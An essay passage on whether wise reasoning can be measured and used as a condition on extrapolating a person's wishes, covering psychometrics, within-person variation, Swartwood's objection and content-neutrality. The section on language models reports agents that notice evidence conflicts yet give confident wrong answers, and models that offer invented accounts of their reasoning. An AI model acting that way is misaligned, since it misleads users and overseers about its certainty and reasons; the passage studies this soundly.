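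Glück and Weststrate's view that each measure captures one part of a larger whole is more plausible than the view that the measures are largely unrelated and share only the name "wisdom". But their view is hard to refute, because a researcher can say the same of any set of loosely related tests. It would gain support if the measures together predicted how people behave in difficult situations much better than any one of them did alone.

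Differences of method probably also matter. The open-ended dilemmas and the SWIS questionnaire come from the same model of wise reasoning, so they should capture the same facet. Yet in Glück and Weststrate's table of findings, scores on the dilemmas correlate with accumulated knowledge, agreeableness and some aspects of well-being, while SWIS scores correlate with openness, extraversion, emotional intelligence, emotion regulation and mindfulness. Researchers may not have tested the same traits with both methods, but the contrast is what one would expect if dilemma scores partly reflect the ability to compose a good answer and SWIS scores partly reflect an interest in one's own feelings.

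Measurement error could account for some of the remaining disagreement, because it lowers correlations. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With alpha as the reliability (0.90 for the SWIS and 0.71 for the rated dilemmas), a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.71), or about 0.38, so the measures would still disagree substantially. But alpha doesn't capture changes in a person's performance from one occasion to another. If each measure's reliability were only 0.48, the correlation between SWIS scores taken two years apart, the corrected figure would be about 0.6, and much of the disagreement might come from testing people only once.

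An independent way of identifying wise people would help to settle the matter, but researchers have none. Good results are an obvious candidate. Glück and Weststrate think wise behaviour makes them more likely, which researchers could test over many cases, but they don't think behaviour has to turn out well to be wise, just as they would call an attack aggressive even if it did no harm. Huang and colleagues mention a study that comes fairly close to such a test, in which scores on their three criteria predicted clinical psychologists' judgments of how far a piece of advice might help to prevent a suicide. This is better than comparing one wisdom test with another, but the psychologists were still giving an opinion about the advice, without knowing what it would have led anyone to do.

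### Scoring by computer

Trained raters are slow, and an extrapolation procedure might produce far more reasoning than people could read. Software can already find patterns in written reasoning. Grossmann and colleagues used language-processing software to map the themes in texts by participants whose wisdom scores were in the top or bottom quarter of their sample. The high scorers used more themes, both abstract and concrete, than the low scorers.

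This analysis compares groups that the researchers had already sorted by wisdom score, and doesn't score new answers. A language model can be told to score them using the human raters' guide, but designers would need to know how closely its scores agree with the raters'. A fair test would use answers that the model hadn't seen during development and raters who didn't know its scores. It should also compare the model's agreement with the raters to their agreement with each other. If two raters differ by one point on a quarter of the answers, a model that differs from each of them equally often does about as well as another person would.

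High agreement between a model and human raters could still be misleading. A model that always gave one point more than the raters would correlate with them perfectly but pass too many people. A model that learns to match human raters will probably also copy their mistakes. If they give marks for seeking compromise, so will the model, and because it works quickly, it would apply that preference to many cases. People or systems that knew the scoring guide might also tailor their answers to it, whether a model or a human did the scoring.

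### Thresholds and rankings

A designer who wanted to use one of these measures as a condition would need a pass mark. Researchers rarely need one, because they mostly compare groups or look for correlations. Grossmann and colleagues defined high scorers as the top quarter of their own sample, so a person who counted as a high scorer might not have done so in a wiser sample. A score of 3.5 on the SWIS has no fixed meaning either, because it shows only that people rated the statements between "moderately" and "a lot" on average, however they understood those words.

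Scores are also too imprecise to separate people who are close together. Suppose SWIS scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and an alpha of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is then 0.7 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 0.22 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 points either side of a score. If the pass mark were 3.5, a person who scored 3.3 could pass and a person who scored 3.7 could fail on another set of similar statements.

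A usable threshold would have to refer to the content of an answer. For considering other perspectives, the threshold could require a reasoner to name each affected party and what it has at stake. For uncertainty and change, it could require at least one relevant unknown and two ways events might go. For humility, it could require one specific way in which the reasoner's own view might be wrong. Two raters should be able to agree about whether an answer contains these things, although someone would first have to list the affected parties. Raters could check for compromise just as easily, by seeing whether each side gives something up, but that doesn't make compromise any more suitable as a requirement.

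These thresholds would be low. Nora's answer would meet the one for humility and probably the other two. To set a higher threshold, a designer would have to judge whether her doubt was as strong as the evidence justified, or whether she had given Tom's fear enough weight. At best, raters can rank answers by the quality of the doubt. Ranking them by how well they balance interests is harder, because raters who disagree about how much Tom's neighbours matter will rank the answers differently. People often adopt an outsider's viewpoint without showing it in what they write, so a designer would mostly have to rely on self-report for that component.

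A ranking could still be useful if a machine simulated several ways Nora might think the matter through. The machine could give more weight to the ones that raters ranked higher, without deciding that any was wise enough. Each score would apply to one piece of reasoning about one question, which fits the evidence better than certifying Nora as a wise person. But the designer would have to choose how much more weight to give a higher rank, since none of the measures determines this.

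## How much wise reasoning varies within one person

Nora might think fairly about a neighbour's quarrel on Monday and badly about her own farm on Tuesday. To work out what the wise version of Nora would choose, we would have to decide whether that version reasons as she did on Monday or on Tuesday. How serious this problem is depends on how much people's reasoning varies between occasions, which psychologists can find out only by testing the same people repeatedly.

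### Traits, states and variance

A state is how a person thinks, feels or acts on one occasion. A trait is a lasting tendency to be in certain states more than other people are. A single test can't separate the two. If Nora scores 2 out of 5 today, she may usually reason poorly, or she may be having a bad day.

Suppose Nora and Tom each rate their reasoning in four different conflicts. The scores are invented.

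| | Conflict 1 | Conflict 2 | Conflict 3 | Conflict 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Every score is 1 point away from that person's own average, so the variance within people is 1. The two averages are each 0.5 points away from the overall average of 3.5, so the variance between people is 0.5², or 0.25. Differences between people therefore account for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or 20 per cent. Tom is wiser on average, but Nora's highest score is still above Tom's lowest.

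That share is called the intraclass correlation. If it were 0.20 and many people took the test twice, each time about a different conflict, their two scores would correlate at about 0.20. Real studies need far more than two people, and researchers correct for differences between people's averages that arise by chance. The variance within people also includes careless answers and other measurement errors, so it overstates how much their reasoning changes.

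Familiar personality traits are steadier than wise reasoning. In *Assessing Personality in Daily Life*, Ferguson, Pasquini and colleagues (2021) had 86 older adults rate themselves for a median of 17 days. The intraclass correlation was 0.576 for extraversion and 0.730 for neuroticism.

### A nine-day diary

In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) asked 152 people in Germany to keep a diary for nine days. Each day, they recalled a bad experience from the day before, usually an argument, and described how they had responded. The researchers looked for intellectual humility, self-transcendence (seeing the event from beyond one's own position), and consideration of other people's perspectives and of compromise.

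Jarrett (2016), in *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*, reports that some people reasoned more wisely than others on average, but that these differences were smaller than the amount one person typically varied from one situation to another. The researchers concluded that estimating someone's usual level would take at least nine separate occasions. A standard formula shows why so many might be necessary. If single scores correlate at 0.20, averages over nine occasions correlate at (9 × 0.20) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.20), or about 0.69.

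When people reasoned more wisely than was usual for them, they also reported more positive emotions, a broader view of the event and more forgiveness. A high average across the nine days was associated with few of these benefits. This is weak support for scoring Nora's reasoning about the farm rather than Nora herself, since participants reported their reasoning and feelings together, and a good mood may have led them to rate both more favorably. Forgiving someone also doesn't show that a person made the right decision.

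Scores rose during the nine days, probably because keeping the diary made people reflect. Repeatedly observing Nora to find her usual level might therefore raise that level.

### A year of difficult events

*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) followed 499 North American adults for a year. Participants repeatedly reconstructed a difficult event and rated how much they had shown intellectual humility, recognized uncertainty and change, considered other perspectives, and searched for compromise. *None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2021), which appears to describe the same group, reports four waves of questions, three months apart, each about the most significant recent adverse event. Independent raters sorted the events into seven types, including social conflict, economic hardship and major trauma, so the events were more varied than the arguments in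 the diary study, and many were more serious.

Dorfman and colleagues found little evidence that people became wiser over the year, and some evidence that people who faced health problems became less wise. In *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022), one of the researchers told PsyPost that the team had not measured participants' wisdom before the study began, and that growth might take longer than a year.

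Smith and colleagues used the repeated measurements to test three assumptions behind much research on wisdom, and found evidence against all three. The first is that a common trait produces all the features of wise reasoning. The second is that people show these features consistently across situations. The third is that features which correlate across people also correlate within one person over time.

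People were inconsistent in their use of the four features and in how relevant they thought each one was. Both varied with the situation and were less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. Some of this variation may be sensible. Someone who has just learned that she has cancer may have nobody to compromise with, so a low score for seeking compromise wouldn't mean that she was reasoning less wisely.

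Patterns across people may not hold across occasions in one person's life, and this mismatch is easier to miss. Suppose people who are usually humble also tend to seek compromise. Nora may still not seek compromise more when she is humbler than usual, because on those days she may decide that she doesn't understand the dispute well enough to propose terms. An extrapolation changes one person, so a designer needs to know what happens to Nora when she becomes humbler. Comparing humble people with arrogant people may give the wrong answer. Evidence about changes within one person is scarce. Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Wisdom in time* and found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops, or what it leads to, rest on data from a single point in time.

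### One trait or a network

Wisdom researchers had reason to expect a common trait, because people who score well on one feature tend to score well on the others. In 2019, Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes still reported in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* that the features converge on a latent factor. Researchers infer this unobserved quantity from correlations, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. If general wisdom is such a factor, it causes both Nora's humility and her attentiveness to Tom.

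Smith and colleagues found that a network model, in which the features are connected directly, fitted their data better than factor models did. For example, Nora's humility might lead her to ask Tom what he wants, his answer might show her that the situation could change, and a compromise might then seem possible. The features would correlate because each makes others more likely, without any general wisdom causing them.

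If the features of wise reasoning share a common factor, a designer could treat a good score on two or three of them as fair evidence about the rest. If they form a network, the designer would have to check each feature separately, but improving one might improve its neighbours.

The network model's better fit is better evidence that the four features are distinct than that any particular one influences another, and it doesn't prove that humility causes perspective-taking. The four features have six correlations between them. A single-factor model has to reproduce all six using four numbers, one for each feature's connection to the factor, while a network can have up to six links. Networks therefore fit more easily, and a fair comparison has to penalize them for the extra links. Some networks and factor models also predict the same correlations.

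Repeated measurements can help separate these possibilities. *Psychometric network models from time series and panel data* distinguishes links between features on the same occasion, links from one occasion to the next, and links between people's stable averages. But if Nora's humility prompts her to question Tom within five minutes, measurements three months apart are unlikely to show which came first.

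### The trait theorists' reply

Psychologists who defend traits accept that people vary. According to whole trait theory, a trait is the distribution of a person's states, including their average and how much they vary. Nora's scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4 would then describe her trait and wouldn't be evidence that she lacks one.

Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, tested this theory on 24 character strengths. They asked 199 German-speaking participants, mostly Swiss students, to describe themselves in general and then to report each day for two weeks how far they had shown each strength. For 18 strengths, the general description correlated with the average of the daily reports at 0.30 or more, the researchers' chosen threshold. These included judgment, perspective and humility, the strengths closest to wise reasoning, but not fairness. The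 threshold was low, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance. Zachry, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *Situation-based contingencies underlying wisdom-content manifestations*, got a stronger result for intellectual humility alone. It varied a lot within each person, but people's average states correlated strongly with their trait scores.

People who rated themselves higher on perspective varied slightly more from day to day in the strengths they showed. This fits the idea that some strengths depend on the occasion. For example, a person can forgive only after someone has wronged them.

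Much of the disagreement concerns how much stability a trait requires. Wagner and Gander cite a median correlation of 0.46 over two years as high stability for a measure with one question per strength. SWIS scores were about as stable over the same interval, but Brienza and colleagues called people's consistency modest. Stability is also harder to achieve on the SWIS, because people answer about a new event each time.

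Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, accept much of this reply. They estimate that wise reasoning varies at least as much within people as between them, citing King Solomon, whose private life was foolish. But they don't deny that wise reasoning has a trait component. The reply therefore answers the claim that wisdom is only a state. It doesn't support the assumption that a single trait underlies all of wise reasoning, because humility and perspective-taking could each have a stable average without sharing a cause.

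### Circumstances that shift the scores

Some of the variation is predictable. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) found in three experiments with 693 participants that people reasoned more wisely about someone else's problems than about their own. Telling them to take a distanced view removed the difference. Wording alone can create some of that distance. The University of Waterloo's *New research shows we can train ourselves to be wise* describes diarists who wrote about their own conflicts in the third person, so a diarist named Nora would ask "Why is Nora feeling this way?" After a month, their reasoning had improved more than that of people who wrote in the first person or had no instructions.

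People in the German diary study also reported wiser reasoning when others were present than when they were alone. Grossmann and colleagues add that people reason more wisely about conflicts with someone of higher status. They cite an older experiment in which people gave wiser answers after talking a problem over with someone close to them, but they call it inconclusive because the groups spent different amounts of time on the task.

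### Which version of Nora

Carlsmith worried that different idealizations of one person might diverge. A person's conclusions can also vary between occasions, before anyone has given her new information or a faster mind. Suppose Nora considers the farm on four occasions, knowing the same facts each time. The scores and conclusions are again invented.

| Occasion | Score | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
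| Alone, after a large bill arrives | 2.0 | Sell everything |
| Alone, on a quiet Sunday | 3.0 | Sell everything |
| Talking with Tom | 4.0 | Sell the fields and keep the farmhouse |
| Writing about herself in the third person | 4.5 | Lease the farm for five years |

If the designer chooses Nora's best observed state, the answer is to lease the farm. She has reasoned this way before, so the standard isn't beyond her. But her best score depends partly on luck and on how many times she is scored. If her scores followed a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, her best of two would average about 3.6 and her best of nine about 4.5. A fifth occasion might produce a higher score and a different wish. Her best reasoning might also be about another matter, such as the neighbour's quarrel, which would leave the designer with no answer about the farm.

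Nora's average score is about 3.4, but selling, leasing and keeping the farmhouse can't be averaged. The designer could use the occasion closest to the average, the quiet Sunday, and conclude that she wants to sell everything. Or the designer could count every occasion equally, which would give half the weight to selling everything and a quarter to each of the other options. Both methods are less sensitive to one lucky score, but their results depend on how many large bills arrived while someone was observing her. Both also idealize Nora very little, since they treat her usual lapses as part of what she wants.

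The remaining approach is to fix the circumstances in which she reflects and accept whatever she concludes. She keeps the farmhouse if the designer requires a conversation with Tom, but leases the farm if the designer requires her to write in the third person. The designer can justify either requirement without knowing the outcome, and other people can check whether she met it. Talking to Tom can correct her mistakes about him, and writing in the third person can draw her attention away from her own immediate worries.

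But circumstances can change a conclusion without improving the reasoning. Nora might give up part of the sale because Tom looks miserable across the table. An employee may consider her manager's view carefully mainly because he can fire her. In the year-long study, people who were more distressed than usual reported more wise reasoning three months later, but that is a poor reason to distress someone before asking what she wants. The same circumstances may help some people more than others. In Grossmann, Sahdra and Ciarrochi's *A Heart and A Mind* (2016), a distanced view strengthened the link between wise reasoning and heart rate variability, a bodily measure associated with mental self-control.

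Fixing the circumstances is still the most defensible of the three, provided the designer chooses them before seeing the results. The designer could also run the procedure under several reasonable sets of circumstances. If Nora refused to sell to a particular developer in all of them, it wouldn't matter which set represented her wise self. Where her conclusions differed, as they do about the lease, the results would reveal variation in her wishes that a single set would have hidden.

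## Sounding wise and judging wisely

Whichever occasion a designer picks, most of the evidence about how Nora reasoned comes from what she wrote. Phrases such as "I could be wrong" or "on the other hand" are markers of wise reasoning. The process is the reasoning these markers are supposed to reveal, and the verdict is what she decides to do about the farm. Nora could write the phrases without doing the reasoning, or reason well and still decide badly.

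### Two councillors with one transcript

Petra and Quinn sit on a council deciding whether to move a riverside village. An engineer has reported that the flood wall is unsound. Both write the same statement: "I may be wrong about the wall. The older residents would lose homes they love, and the river may behave differently in thirty years. On balance, we should move." Petra would have voted to stay if the engineer had found the wall sound. Quinn's family owns the land where the new village would go, and he would have voted to move whatever the report contained.

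Raters who saw only the statements would have to give both the same score. They also couldn't tell whether moving was right. If the engineer made a mistake and the wall would have stood for a century, Petra reasoned well but voted for an expensive error. If the wall is about to collapse, Quinn voted the right way for a bad reason.

A marker is still some evidence of the process if people who use the process use the marker more often than people who don't. Suppose that 40 of 100 councillors would change their minds if the facts went against them. Of these, 32 write "I may be wrong", and so do 18 of the other 60. So 32 of the 50 who write it (64 per cent) would change their minds. Now suppose the council starts publishing humility scores, and 95 per cent of each group write the phrase. Of the 95 councillors who now write it, 38 would change their minds, which is 40 per cent, the same as in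 the council as a whole. The phrase is no longer evidence that a councillor would change their mind, although nobody's reasoning has changed.

Readiness to change one's mind isn't always a good sign. Garrison would not have accepted slavery on learning that emancipation would ruin the owners, because he didn't think their losses could justify it. A fairer test is whether reasoners adjust their conclusions to the facts they treat as relevant. Quinn wrote about the wall as if its condition mattered to his vote, so we can criticize him by his own standard.

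### The practical wisdom objection

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition use "practical wisdom", or phronesis, for the understanding that enables a person to make reliably good decisions about how to live. Swartwood, in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), argues that psychologists' measures, including the SWIS, don't capture it. In outline:

1. We can be confident that we are measuring a high-level achievement only if our measure depends on a clear standard of success.
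2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement, and success in it means grasping what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations.
3. Psychologists have not tied their measures to a standard of that kind.
4. So we can't be confident that they are measuring practical wisdom or its components.

Chess supports the first premise. Players who can choose the best move on a given board tend to have high ratings, whereas memory for positions is at best weakly connected with skill. Researchers could establish this only because tournament results show who wins.

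Teaching is a closer comparison. An American study followed more than 3,000 teachers and randomly assigned pupils to them. A measure that combined pupils' past results, lesson observations and pupils' evaluations predicted how much each teacher's pupils would achieve. Scores based only on watching videos for good practices, such as giving quality feedback, did not correlate significantly with pupils' gains. Swartwood quotes one explanation, which is that a critical remark may help one pupil but crush another. Scoring a transcript for humility and perspective-taking seems open to the same problem, since what counts as doing either well depends on the case.

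In Swartwood's example, Maryam suspects that a friend's three-year-old son is autistic, but the friend distrusts psychologists and has made it clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion. Maryam can admit the limits of her knowledge, consider how things look to her friend and to the boy, and search for a compromise. She still has to decide how much her friend's distrust of psychologists should count against the early help the boy might get. Swartwood considers this the hardest part of the decision, and the scoring criteria don't cover it.

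He also imagines Huckleberry Finn considering several perspectives on Jim, who is escaping slavery, and concluding that he should turn Jim in because Jim is somebody's property. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim while believing it is wrong. His explicit reasoning is poor but his decision is right, so a bad score can be as misleading as a good one.

Swartwood quotes a 2018 passage by Oakes, Brienza and colleagues that is the nearest thing to a reply from psychologists. They discuss a woman whose husband insists on arguing about politics whenever friends visit, and write that their principles "do not necessarily suggest a single solution" but help a person work through a situation and understand it more accurately. On this view, two people can both reason wisely about the husband and give different advice. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a measure of reasoning to yield one correct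 decision, but the claim that the principles lead to a more accurate understanding still needs evidence.

Swartwood accepts that humility and the other habits are probably necessary for practical wisdom, as knowing the rules is necessary for winning at chess, but he denies that they distinguish experts from novices. If he is right, a designer could still use them to exclude careless reasoners, but not to certify anyone as wise.

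A designer who tried to meet Swartwood's standard would face a circularity. To tie a measure to good all-things-considered decisions, someone must first identify those decisions, and a person who could do that would have little need to extrapolate anybody's wishes. Swartwood also suspects that nobody could write the standard down, because wise decisions don't reduce to a set of rules. He recommends studying practical wisdom without trying to measure it, and compares this with evolutionary theory, which explains how the platypus arose but couldn't have predicted it. This is reasonable advice for researchers, but it doesn't help a designer who must decide whether Petra's reflection counts.

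Other Aristotelians are more hopeful about measurement. The Jubilee Centre (2023), a research institute in Birmingham, tested a multi-part measure of phronesis in young people, partly to study the "gappiness problem", the frequent mismatch between virtuous intentions and behaviour. Its *New Short Phronesis Measure* introduces a short scale that other researchers can use. A scale doesn't remove the difficulty about Quinn if he can give the same answers as Petra. Kristjánsson, a leading Aristotelian, is also cautious about what his own field knows. In a later article, Swartwood quotes his 2022 description of claims about developing and teaching phronesis as "mostly yet-to-be-confirmed empirically".

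### Scores and outcomes

Evidence that wise reasoners make better decisions would partly answer Swartwood, but much of the existing evidence is about well-being. In *Dear AI*, an article first written for the BBC, Robson writes that people who score higher on wise reasoning report happier relationships, less depressive rumination and greater life satisfaction. He adds that wise reasoning predicts well-being better than IQ does. These findings don't show that wise reasoners decide better, since Quinn might be very satisfied with his life after voting to move the village onto his family's land.

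Expert opinion is another common check. For an early measure of wise reasoning, wisdom researchers and counselling professionals ranked answers that the measure's own raters had scored. Agreement between the experts and the raters would show that they admire the same answers, not that those answers lead to good decisions. The psychologists who judged the advice to suicidal students also did so without seeing its results.

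Forecasts are a better test because they can be checked against what happens. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) cites research linking higher general intellectual humility with more accurate judgment and forecasting. This is the most relevant support for humility so far, although a correlation across people doesn't show that humility causes the accuracy.

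Perspectival metacognition also concerns people's humility, but sounding humble can make a forecaster less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says "it could go either way" about everything, and always gives 50 per cent, scores 0.25. Someone who sounds surer, always saying "90 per cent", and is right nine times in ten is much more accurate, with a score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09.

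Even if perspectival metacognition were strongly linked to good forecasting, a designer who used that link to justify a condition on moral reflection would be assuming that the same habits help with both. The council could learn who predicts floods well by comparing predictions with what happened, but nobody has a record of how much an old resident's attachment to her house should have counted.

### Language models that sound wise

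Expressions of doubt and fairness are common in the human writing that language models learn from, so the models can easily produce them. At Robson's request, Grossmann's team gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus letters from an advice column. In one, a newly married woman objected to her husband's demand that she go to bed whenever he did. GPT-4's reply scored 2 out of 3 each for recognizing possible change, seeking compromise and predicting a resolution, and 0 for humility and for considering different perspectives. GPT-4 suggested compromise just after calling the husband's behaviour controlling, which is a reason to doubt that compromise was the right advice.

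Grossmann called the analysis quick and informal, and the models it covered are now old. They seemed to him to do better than people on several dimensions, though not on humility, but he warned that showing what looks like wise reasoning is very different from using it. Readers were already giving such systems credit for their prose. In a study reported by The Decoder, 501 American adults rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's.

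More recent models also do well at recognizing what experts approve of. *NICE* (2026), a test of social intelligence, compared how models and people ranked answers with how experts ranked them. Models averaged 0.751 for agreement with the experts and people averaged 0.704, although people did better on communication. But social intelligence isn't the same as wisdom, and ranking answers as an expert would is a different task from working out what to do when no expert has supplied the options.

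Humble language is also common now. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' answers stressed that reasonable people can disagree. These disclaimers often delayed a choice, but rarely prevented one when the prompt required a decision. That need not be a fault, since a councillor who has to vote can do so while still in doubt. But if every model adds similar disclaimers, a reader can learn little from them about which model is actually uncertain.

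*CLASH* (2025) found a clearer mismatch between models' reasoning and their answers. It asked models to judge high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of different characters, some of whom would be ambivalent. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-3.1 often used phrases such as "might be acceptable" in their written reasoning but then gave definite answers. Models also struggled to adapt when a character's values changed.

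Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Accurate but Not Humble*. They tested agents, which are language models that can search the web and use other tools over many steps. In one part of the study, they found out what a model believed about a factual question, then gave it two passages that either contradicted each other or agreed. In another part, the agents worked on long research problems about which the model began with a confident but false belief. The researchers measured whether the agents noticed a conflict along the way, whether they took a further step to resolve it, and whether they admitted doubt in the final answer if that answer was wrong.

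Agents often noticed a conflict without admitting it. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 per cent for noticing conflicts in one set of problems, on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, but when its final answer was wrong, it often mentioned no remaining uncertainty. Across agents and tasks, the estimated share of wrong answers in which the agent admitted doubt fell from about 38 per cent where accuracy was low to under 10 per cent where it was high. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may be partly responsible, because a guess can earn a mark and "I don't know" earns nothing.

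They then added a short instruction asking agents to consider other readings of the evidence, name unresolved conflicts, and report their own scores on the three behaviours. The table gives the results on MoNaCo, one of the research benchmarks.

| Model | Wrong answers that admitted doubt, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

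GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent at the same time. On a second benchmark, its admissions rose by 28 percentage points and its accuracy fell by 6. The researchers didn't report whether these falls were statistically significant, but the results give no reason to think that the humbler answers were better.

The instruction may have helped GPT-5 express doubt it already had, or merely made it add doubtful phrases. The admission rate can't distinguish the two because it covers only wrong answers, so an agent that added "I may be wrong" to everything would score 100 per cent. Comparing it with the rate for correct answers would help. If GPT-5 admitted doubt in 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones, a reader could use the admissions to decide what to check, but not if the rates were equal.

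Johnson and colleagues explain why training can produce this problem. Developers usually reward a model for its outputs rather than the reasoning behind them, and a judge may like an output for the wrong reasons. The resulting system could often make the same decisions as a wise person without reasoning wisely. As one remedy, they suggest having the model state both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding only the right combination. But a stated strategy is also an output, and a model could learn to write "I should consult the residents" because that sentence earns a reward.

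They also point to research from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that models explain their reasoning by inventing plausible accounts instead of reporting what produced their answers. Quinn's statement was misleading in the same way, although he may have known it was false, while a model can give a false account without knowing it.

A perfect imitator of a wise person would be as useful as the wise person in cases like those it was trained on. The difference matters in unfamiliar cases, where an imitator may have nothing to copy. Extrapolation consists largely of such cases, because nobody has been idealized yet.

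### Separating the marker from the process

The council could check Petra's and Quinn's judgment directly by giving them a report that instead finds the wall sound and seeing who changes their vote. It should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the engineer's name, because someone whose vote changes with any new detail isn't reasoning well either.

Repeating this with Petra is difficult because she would remember the first report. Researchers can give different versions to different people, but that tells them about the group, not about Petra. They can restart a language model without its memory of the first version, though they need many runs because its answers vary. Suppose a model recommends moving the village in 70 of 100 runs when the wall is unsound and in 68 when it is sound. Its stated concern about the wall then has almost no effect on its advice. Sun and colleagues used a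 version of this check when they gave an agent the same question with agreeing and with conflicting passages. Their longer research tasks compared different questions, so those results are harder to interpret.

A second check is to attach a cost to the concession. Quinn can write "I may be wrong about the wall" for free, so his willingness to pay for another survey is better evidence of his doubt. Suppose moving would waste £10 million if the wall is sound, while staying would cost much more if it isn't. A councillor who sees a 30 per cent chance that the wall is sound should be willing to pay up to 0.3 × £10 million, or £3 million, for a survey that would settle the question. If Quinn won't spend even £500,000, he either puts the chance below 5 per cent or doesn't care about the waste.

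Costly concessions can mislead too. A vain councillor might pay for the survey just to look humble, especially if the money is public. The survey also helps only with doubts that more information could settle. For moral questions, one could reasonably ask instead whether Petra will accept a plan that the council can reverse at some expense if she turns out to be wrong.

A third check is to hide the scoring rule, since people who know that raters reward perspective-taking can mention a few perspectives to score well. Sun and colleagues named the behaviours under test in their instruction to the agents, so their results show what the agents could do on request rather than what they would do unprompted. Familiar test questions cause a similar problem. The eight models in the 2025 study readily recognized standard dilemmas and described the usual controversies before choosing. Johnson and colleagues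 recommend changing the content of published tasks so that they look different but keep the same structure.

In an extrapolation, hiding the scoring rule would conflict with the condition that people know everything the AI knows, which includes how it scores their reasoning. The designer could withhold that one fact, but well-informed people might infer it from the published research on wisdom. Changing the evidence is more robust, because Quinn can know exactly how the check works and still not know which report was altered.

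### A procedure that can inspect the mind

A machine that could simulate Petra and Quinn would have an advantage over any psychologist, because it could tell them apart despite their identical transcripts. It could run each of them once with each report, starting from the same memories, and find that only Petra's vote depends on the wall. It could also change Quinn's interests and find that he votes differently if his family owns no land.

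Running Petra again seems a safer method for the machine than looking inside her for her real reasons. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of what such a search might find. On one, people can observe some of the thoughts that guide their behaviour, so they can accurately report a conscious doubt. On the other, the mind is "flat". It contains no hidden store of reasons, and people who explain themselves are inferring a story from what they did. If the second view is right, there may be nothing inside Petra corresponding to the reason "I doubted the wall", but by running her again the machine could still discover that a different report would have changed her vote.

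The flat view also supports a modest defence of markers. Johnson and colleagues note that an explanation invented after the fact can constrain what a person later thinks and does. If Quinn has told the village in writing that the wall matters to him, he may be embarrassed to ignore a second report. His statement could then bring about some of the process that was missing when he made it.

The machine could vary the report, the weather, the residents' wishes and many other things, so someone has to decide which of these changes ought to affect the vote. Varying only the facts that Petra called relevant avoids imposing the designer's views, but it misses anything she wrongly ignored. A vote that responds properly to the evidence may still not be a good one, since Petra may give the residents' attachment too little weight every time.

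People would also have to trust the machine's account of what it found. The designers could test it on artificial reasoners they had built, some responsive to evidence like Petra and some indifferent to it like Quinn, and count how often it told them apart. Good results would support its reports about minds of that kind, but would give weaker support to its reports about a person who had thought for a thousand years, because the designers would have no such person whose reasoning they already understood to test it on.

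## Whether wise reasoning constrains what a person values

A machine that reran Petra's reasoning with a different report could show that her vote depends on the wall, but not that she cares about the people who live behind it. If a councillor who wanted the villagers to drown could reason as wisely as one who wanted to save them, requiring wise reasoning would do nothing to keep cruelty out of the extrapolation.

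### The charge of content-neutrality

A condition on reflection is content-neutral if a reasoner with any values, including cruel ones, could meet it. The charge that wise reasoning is content-neutral runs as follows:

1. The components of perspectival metacognition govern how a person reasons, not what the person ultimately wants.
2. A person with cruel aims can reason in that way.
3. A condition excludes a set of values only if nobody who holds those values can meet it.
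4. So requiring perspectival metacognition excludes no values.

The first premise fits the published definitions. In *Navigating the unknown*, for instance, perspectival metacognition regulates a person's choice among strategies, and strategies can serve almost any aim. The conclusion goes slightly too far because the second premise covers only cruel aims, and some other values conflict with the habits. A man who prizes unquestioning obedience to a prophet can't keep that value and seriously ask whether the prophet is wrong. A more careful version of the charge is that the condition excludes few values and none of the worst ones. The third premise also sets a high standard, since a condition that made cruelty rarer would be useful even if some cruel people still met it.

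The older phrases in Yudkowsky's formula are content-neutral too. Even "were more the people we wished we were" protects Steve only because Fred already disapproves of killing out of hatred, and a murderer who didn't would keep his plan. Wise reasoning is therefore no worse than the formula in this respect, but a designer might have hoped it would be better.

### Caligula, the man who ignores Tuesdays, and the swindler

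The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has all the facts, makes no errors of logic and has no values that conflict with that aim.

Caligula can easily meet most of the components of wise reasoning. He is humble enough to admit that he may be wrong about which punishment a prisoner dreads most, and he considers the prisoner's perspective to find out. He recognizes uncertainty and change when he prepares for a revolt, and he defers to the expertise of an experienced torturer. The only difficult component is viewpoint balancing, which requires him to recognize and integrate conflicting interests. Caligula recognizes the prisoner's interest in avoiding pain and integrates it into his plans as something to defeat. He meets the whole condition if that counts as balancing.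 If the prisoner's interest must instead count in favour of sparing him, Caligula fails, but then the component already includes a moral requirement.

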